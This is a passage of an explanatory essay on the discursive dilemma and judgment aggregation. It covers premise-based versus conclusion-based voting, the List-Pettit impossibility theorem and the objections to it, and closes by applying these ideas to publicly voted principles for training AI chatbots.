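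So only the last reply defends premise-based voting. The others defend the broader demand that a group's positions be consistent, and Pettit presents all three as ways to collectivise reason. In his article on depoliticising government, he makes this broader demand a fourth requirement of deliberative democracy. He argues that groups should take steps to correct inconsistent results, and that groups that cannot, such as large electorates, should not decide policy.

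This broader position fits badly with Pettit's argument about overlap. The case for a retrial depends on A and B having accepted different grounds. If A had accepted both and B neither, each ground would still have failed by two votes to one, but only A would have wanted a retrial. A court that orders a retrial because A and B both want one gives weight to the overlap that Pettit called irrelevant.

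The court therefore needs a principle for deciding when to depart from its premises. In a note, Pettit interprets Kornhauser and Sager's metavote as a way to supply one. The judges could vote on whether following the premises would lead to a certain result and on whether the court ought to avoid that result. Their answers would justify the choice of method, and others could contest those answers. But Guerra-Pujol's objection to the metavote applies here too, since the votes on these questions could produce another paradox.

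### Where the premises come from

In a court, legal doctrine and the parties' claims determine which questions matter. Valeria Ottonelli, a philosopher at the University of Genoa, objects in *Errore deliberativo e legittimità democratica* (2005) that nothing does this in a democracy. Building on Kornhauser and Sager's later criticism of Pettit, she points out that his examples take their premises as given and that he does not explain who sets the agenda. Democratic debate is also supposed to let minorities question accepted ways of arguing, including what counts as a reason for what. And a mismatch between votes seems irrational only to someone who thinks of the group as a single mind, which is a poor description of a divided society.

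The choice of premises can change the result. In *Democracy and Argument*, the philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz imagine a proposal that should pass if A or B is true and C or D is also true. A majority rejects each of the four claims, but one majority accepts "A or B" and another accepts "C or D". The proposal fails if the group votes on the four claims separately and passes if it votes on the two combined claims.

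The best reply is Ottonelli's own, which does not rely on the idea of a group mind. She considers seven voters and a proposal that requires two premises. Two voters accept only the first premise, two accept only the second, and three accept both, so the proposal fails by four votes to three. The four opponents share no reason for rejecting it, since each pair thinks the other pair's reason is wrong. The three supporters agree with one another, and two of the four opponents accept each of their premises. If a majority owes the minority a public justification, this one cannot provide it. Ottonelli therefore reaches roughly Pettit's verdict, on the ground that the majority's decision lacks legitimacy.

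She also argues that a democracy does not need formal votes on premises for this to matter. The American and British governments justified the Iraq war by saying that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. When nobody found any, critics could hold the governments to that reason.

This reply is strongest when a majority imposes something on a minority. In the retrial case it would count against Judges A and B, who also lack a shared reason, so the defendant would lose. It also does not apply when there is no minority. List describes legislators who all want to protect a natural habitat, a third for scientific reasons, a third for religious reasons and a third for economic ones. Premise-based voting rejects every reason and leaves the habitat unprotected. Ottonelli thinks unanimous votes are too unlikely in large assemblies to be a serious problem. But the example suggests that people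 can lack a shared reason without wronging anyone.

### Which procedure is more accurate?

Some people value democracy because it tends to find the right answer, often citing Condorcet's jury theorem. They would have a reason to resist Pettit's proposal if conclusion-based voting were more accurate. In an appendix to his 2001 article, Pettit and Rabinowicz compare the two procedures for a group of three in which each member has a 2/3 chance of judging each of two premises correctly. The conclusion is true only if both premises are true, each premise is as likely to be true as false, and all the judgments are independent.

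The appendix distinguishes being right from being right for the right reasons. Suppose the danger in the workplace is serious but the safety measure is useless. An employee who thinks the danger is trivial and the measure effective will correctly oppose the sacrifice, even though she is wrong about both the danger and the measure.

Premise-based voting reaches the right conclusion for the right reasons 55% of the time. The appendix gives a figure equal to 44% for conclusion-based voting, but this is the chance for a single member. The appendix's method gives about 42% for a majority. If right conclusions reached for the wrong reasons also count, conclusion-based voting is right more often, at 81% against 77%.

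Most of that lead comes from an error. The appendix averages one member's accuracy over all possible situations, then applies the jury theorem as if the members' successes were independent. But the members all face the same situation, and when both premises are true, the conclusion is harder for all of them to get right. Bovens and Rabinowicz instead calculate the majority's accuracy in each situation, then average the results. For the same group, their formula gives 78.3% for conclusion-based voting and 77.4% for premise-based voting.

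Bovens and Rabinowicz also prove the claim that matters most to Pettit, that premise-based voting is better at reaching the right conclusion for the right reasons. If a majority of members are each right about both premises, then a majority is right about each premise, but the reverse does not hold because different majorities can be right about different premises. Premise-based voting is usually also better at reaching the right conclusion regardless of the reasons, but conclusion-based voting can be better if the group is small, its members are not very competent, and the conclusion is unlikely to be true.

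Pettit thinks a correct conclusion should count only if it is reached for the right reasons, because deliberation is supposed to produce understanding rather than lucky guesses. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that some philosophers define knowledge as true belief that comes from a reliable method. On that definition, the procedure that is right more often may also produce more knowledge. A defendant also has more interest in a correct verdict than in how the judges reached it.

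A single accuracy figure can mislead. List gives the example of a medical test that always comes back negative. If the disease is very rare, the test is nearly always right, but it is useless because it never detects the disease. Accuracy should therefore be measured separately for cases where the conclusion is true and cases where it is false. Suppose that three judges are each right with probability 0.7 on each of two independent premises, both of which must be true for the conclusion to hold.

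| Which premises are true? | Correct decision | Premise-based voting accepts | Conclusion-based voting accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Accept | 61% | 49% |
| Only one | Reject | 17% | 11% |
| Neither | Reject | 5% | 2% |

The first two rows mirror the figures for the criminal appeal, where one good ground was enough. A majority is right about any one premise with probability 0.784, so premise-based voting accepts a true conclusion with probability 0.784 × 0.784, or 0.615. If only one premise is true, premise-based voting accepts a false conclusion when a majority is right about the true premise and a majority is wrong about the false one, which has probability 0.784 × 0.216, or 0.169. A single judge makes the same mistake with probability 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and at least two of the three judges make it with probability 0.114.

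Premise-based voting thus accepts more true conclusions but also more false ones. In the contract case, it would help plaintiffs with good claims and harm some defendants who owe nothing. If each premise is true half the time, both procedures are right about 81% of the time overall.

With more judges of the same ability, premise-based voting does better than conclusion-based voting. A court of 101 would almost always recognise a true conclusion by voting on the premises, but only about 42% of the time by voting on the conclusion, because each judge is slightly more likely than not to miss it.

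These results assume that people are good at judging the premises, but they aren't always. List describes experts who can usually tell whether a space shuttle has a dangerous fault but seldom identify the faulty part. If they suspect different parts, a majority will clear each one, and premise-based voting will lead them to declare the shuttle safe. A direct vote on whether it is safe would probably reveal the danger.

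## The dispute over which groups need consistent reasons, and its bearing on AI values

Pettit argued that groups should keep their positions consistent, but premise-based voting, his usual way of doing so, can override what most members want. List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no voting rule can guarantee consistency if it also meets three conditions that majority voting and many other rules satisfy.

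### The impossibility theorem

The theorem concerns a group whose members each accept or reject several connected propositions, and a rule that turns their answers into answers for the group. "Universal domain" requires the rule to work for every combination of views the members could rationally hold. "Anonymity" requires the result to stay the same if members swap their answers, so nobody's views get special weight. "Systematicity" requires the group's answer on each proposition to depend only on the members' answers on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

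List and Pettit require the group to be as rational as they assume its members are. Its answers must be complete (it accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts any proposition under consideration that follows from those it already accepts). No rule can meet all these demands if the propositions include "p", "q", "p and q" and their negations. The same is true of other logical connections, such as "if p then q".

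*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) illustrates the proof with three experts who make predictions about 2050. Let p be the claim that greenhouse gases will exceed a certain concentration, and q the claim that the Arctic Ocean will be free of ice. As usual in logic, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false.

| | p | If p then q | Not q |
|---|---|---|---|
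| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each expert is consistent, and each proposition has two supporters. Anonymity means that only the number of supporters can matter. Systematicity means that propositions with the same number of supporters must get the same answer. The group must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three.

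If the group accepts them all, it accepts p and "if p then q", which together imply q, but it also accepts "not q". If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to accept their opposites, including q and the denial of "if p then q". But q implies "if p then q", so the group contradicts itself again.

The proof does not mention majorities, so it applies to other rules too. A rule that required unanimity would reject all three propositions, but it would also reject their negations, which have one supporter each, and leave the group with no view on anything. The proof also extends to every larger group with an odd number of members. Adding two people, one who accepts p and rejects q and one who does the reverse, gives each of the three propositions exactly one more supporter, and this step can be repeated. In a group with an even number of members, a proposition and its negation can have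 equal support, so a rule that treats them alike must accept both or neither.

The theorem shows that no rule of this kind can prevent contradictions for every combination of views, but it does not predict how often groups will contradict themselves. List and Pettit also admit that systematicity is a demanding condition. A court has a good reason to violate it, since legal doctrine makes contract and breach the grounds for liability, not the other way round.

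### Kornhauser and Sager's objections

Kornhauser and Sager agreed in 2004 that the pattern can arise in any group of three or more, but denied that every such group must make its reasons consistent. They discussed the demand for consistency using Dworkin's term "integrity", the requirement that a political community be as coherent as a single person should be.

A demand for consistency can apply to a group's reasons or to its outcomes, and to a single decision or a series of them. According to Kornhauser and Sager, Dworkin wants judges to make their rulings fit the outcomes of earlier cases, while Pettit wants legislators to make each decision fit the reasons for it. In a paradoxical case, a group cannot follow its majority on both reasons and outcomes, so anyone who favours one over the other needs to justify that choice. List thinks the contrast with Dworkin misrepresents Pettit, who also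 wrote about consistency over time and about several kinds of institution.

Kornhauser and Sager find it absurd to demand common reasons from some groups. In their example, three friends are choosing between a French bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care only about the food, but Patricia thinks the bistro's is better and Lisa prefers the ribs. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food, but she wants to go to the bistro because it is round the corner. If the friends voted on what should matter, they would choose food over convenience by two to one, and they would then judge the rib restaurant's food better by two to one. Those votes would send them to the rib restaurant, even though Patricia and Jane both want to go to the bistro.

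The friends should go to the bistro. They are combining preferences, and a majority vote treats the friends equally and roughly maximises their satisfaction. If Lisa complains, the others can defend majority rule without defending Jane's taste for short walks. Kornhauser and Sager think that many legislative decisions, such as which projects to fund, also combine preferences. This limits Pettit's theory less than it may seem, because he was writing about groups whose votes express judgments.

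Their next example does involve judgments. A community is considering a drastic and costly cut in car emissions. Everyone agrees that the cut is justified if and only if severe warming is coming and no new technology will prevent the harm. Policymaker X believes both. Policymaker Y expects severe warming but also a technology that will prevent the harm, and Policymaker Z expects neither the warming nor the technology. Each premise has majority support, so the group adopts the cut under premise-based voting, although only X supports it.

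Kornhauser and Sager point out that yes-or-no votes also don't show how sure people are. Suppose X is 60% sure of each premise and the two are independent. She should then be only 36% sure that both are true, and may reasonably oppose the cut. All three policymakers would now be against it, but it would still pass under premise-based voting. With other degrees of confidence, premise-based voting would be the better guide, so they reject only a general rule in its favour.

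The example also raises a difficulty for the theorem. List and Pettit treat judgments as all or nothing and require each member to accept whatever follows from her judgments. By that standard, X is irrational if she accepts both premises and opposes the cut. But she may be reasoning correctly about probabilities, so it is not obvious that a group should meet this standard either.

Kornhauser and Sager's main example concerns a question of value. A community divided into three equal groups is considering a law that would ease restrictions on abortion. One group believes that abortion takes a person's life and opposes the law. The other two reject that belief and support the law, one for reasons of gender equality and the other for reasons of personal autonomy.

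| | Does equality justify the law? | Does autonomy justify the law? | Ease the restrictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | No | No | No |
| Group Y | Yes | No | Yes |
| Group Z | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Pettit treats reasons as coming first and outcomes as following from them. Kornhauser and Sager reply that people don't form moral views in this order. Someone may be certain that the restrictions are unjust and still be looking for the principle that explains why. If a principle conflicts with her conviction, she may revise the principle. So members of Groups Y and Z may be surer of the outcome than of either reason. Kornhauser and Sager conclude that the community does have a common reason to change the law, because two-thirds of its members think it is unjust.

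This explains why the supporters need not give up their conclusion. Ottonelli's objection still applies, however, because Groups Y and Z share no reason that they could offer Group X.

### Courts, legislatures and the people they represent

If outcomes can be as basic as reasons, a group needs some way to decide which propositions to treat as premises. Every reason can have a further reason behind it. Kornhauser and Sager write that in court, doctrine "stops the regress". It requires judges to ask whether there was a contract and a breach, but not why people should keep their promises.

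Legislatures have no fixed list of reasons to vote on. Their members vote on motions and amendments, and skilled members can manipulate which of these reach the floor and in what order. A legislature could require its members to vote on a fixed list of reasons, but they would then lose the freedom to argue about what counts as a reason.

Consistency within a single decision would not be enough either. For example, three laws might depend on two claims, A and B. One law is justified only if A is true and B is false, another only if both are false, and the last only if both are true. If a legislature voted on the reasons each time and passed all three laws, it would have both affirmed and denied each claim, so it could not honestly tell a critic that it was committed to its reasons.

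The demand for consistent reasons must therefore cover whole legislative programmes, and perhaps those of successive legislatures. If a new law rests on denying A, it is unclear whether it repeals an old law that rested on affirming A. Kornhauser and Sager think these consequences make a general commitment to reason-based voting unattractive for a democracy.

Representation raises the question of whose reasons should be consistent, the public's or their representatives'. Suppose two-thirds of the public support the abortion law, and all of these supporters accept the equality argument. Their representatives may still be divided as in the table, because a candidate can win votes by supporting the law without sharing the voters' reason for it. If the legislature votes on each reason separately, it will reject a law that most people want for a reason they agree on. The reverse can also happen,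 with a paradoxical split among the public but not among the legislators.

### List and Pettit's reply

List and Pettit replied in *On the Many as One* (2005) that the problem does not depend on dividing a decision into reasons and outcomes. Their theorem concerns logically connected propositions and does not class any of them as premises or conclusions.

Dietrich and List give another example, this time with numbers. Three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's total equals their output per worker times their number of workers. The panel takes the middle estimate for each quantity, which gives 106,000 euros per worker, 26 million workers and a total of 2,900 billion euros. But 106,000 times 26 million is 2,756 billion. The panel has to change at least one figure to make them consistent, and since any two determine the third,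 none of them is naturally the conclusion.

The absence of doctrine in legislatures therefore counts against premise-based voting, but not against requiring consistency. List and Pettit had already conceded in 2002 that nothing marks out certain propositions as premises, and that one person's premise may be another's conclusion.

They also argued that the demand applies to any group that people treat as a single agent continuing over time. A political party like the one in Pettit's budget example has to make its decisions fit together, whereas friends who have dinner together do not have to defend their choice next year. Kornhauser and Sager's three laws can also support this side of the argument. If a legislature offers certain claims as its reasons and both affirms and denies them, it has a problem even if it never voted on them separately.

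List and Pettit's 2002 article describes how a group can escape the theorem by relaxing one of its conditions. A group can give up anonymity by letting one person, or a small board, settle any conflict, perhaps with a right of appeal. Or it can give up systematicity by treating some propositions as premises, if its members can agree on which.

A group can also do without universal domain if its members' views are similar enough in structure. Suppose the members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is always in the majority, so the group's views match hers and are consistent because hers are. Discussion might produce such an arrangement, but nothing guarantees that it will.

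Giving up completeness means leaving some questions open. If a group votes on k propositions and accepts only those with support from more than (k − 1)/k of its members, the accepted propositions will always be consistent. For three propositions, the threshold is two-thirds. If all three pass, fewer than a third of the members reject each one, so those who reject at least one can't make up the whole group, and at least one person must accept all three. Because that person's views are consistent, the three propositions are too. But under this rule, a group with many questions and real disagreements will decide very little.

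Kornhauser and Sager's legislature can use a version of this last escape by passing the abortion law and taking no official position on equality or autonomy. Both sides can accept that solution in some cases, but they disagree about how often it is good enough. List and Pettit think a group that wants others to rely on its word should normally have consistent reasons, and should choose a procedure that provides them. Kornhauser and Sager want a separate argument for each kind of institution, and even for courts they prefer a metavote to a fixed rule.

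The theorem cannot settle this disagreement because it shows what a group must give up to be consistent, but not whether a legislature should give it up. That depends largely on what happens after the vote. If legislators do not agree on the purpose of a law, the officials and judges who apply it have to decide what its purpose is.

### Voting on values for an AI system

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Software sorted the voters into two groups by opinion and scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, merged similar ones and reworded them as principles for training a model. They included each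 principle independently and left the model to resolve conflicts between them.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) interprets training on written principles as judgment aggregation and cites List and Pettit. An invented case shows how the paradox could arise. A user tells a chatbot that she is an adult and asks for drug doses. Three people agree that the chatbot should provide them if and only if both principles below are right.

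| | Adults may have this information | Trust users about their age | Give the doses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

High thresholds make such conflicts rarer but don't rule them out. A principle that 85% of each group accepted would score about 0.72, roughly the lowest score among those selected. If a behaviour depended on five such principles, and people accepted or rejected each one independently, only about 44% would accept all five.

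The participants approved no doctrine for combining principles, so the model has to supply one. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a language model given a list of principles chose the same answer as a simple count of what each principle favoured only 73% of the time. They counted principles, not people, so the connection to public votes is an inference. Participants could also judge concrete cases, as Caputo (2024) proposed in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*. That would expose conflicts like the one in the table but not resolve them.

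The panel excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, whereas *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) counts everyone affected as a stakeholder. By analogy with Kornhauser and Sager's legislature, a panel's opinions could also produce the paradox when the public's do not.

Applying Pettit's idea of contestability to the model is a further inference. Someone must be able to change the model when its reasons prove unsound, and only the developer can do that after the vote. Critics also need to know that the stated principles guide the model, but *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such a model follows any particular principle.
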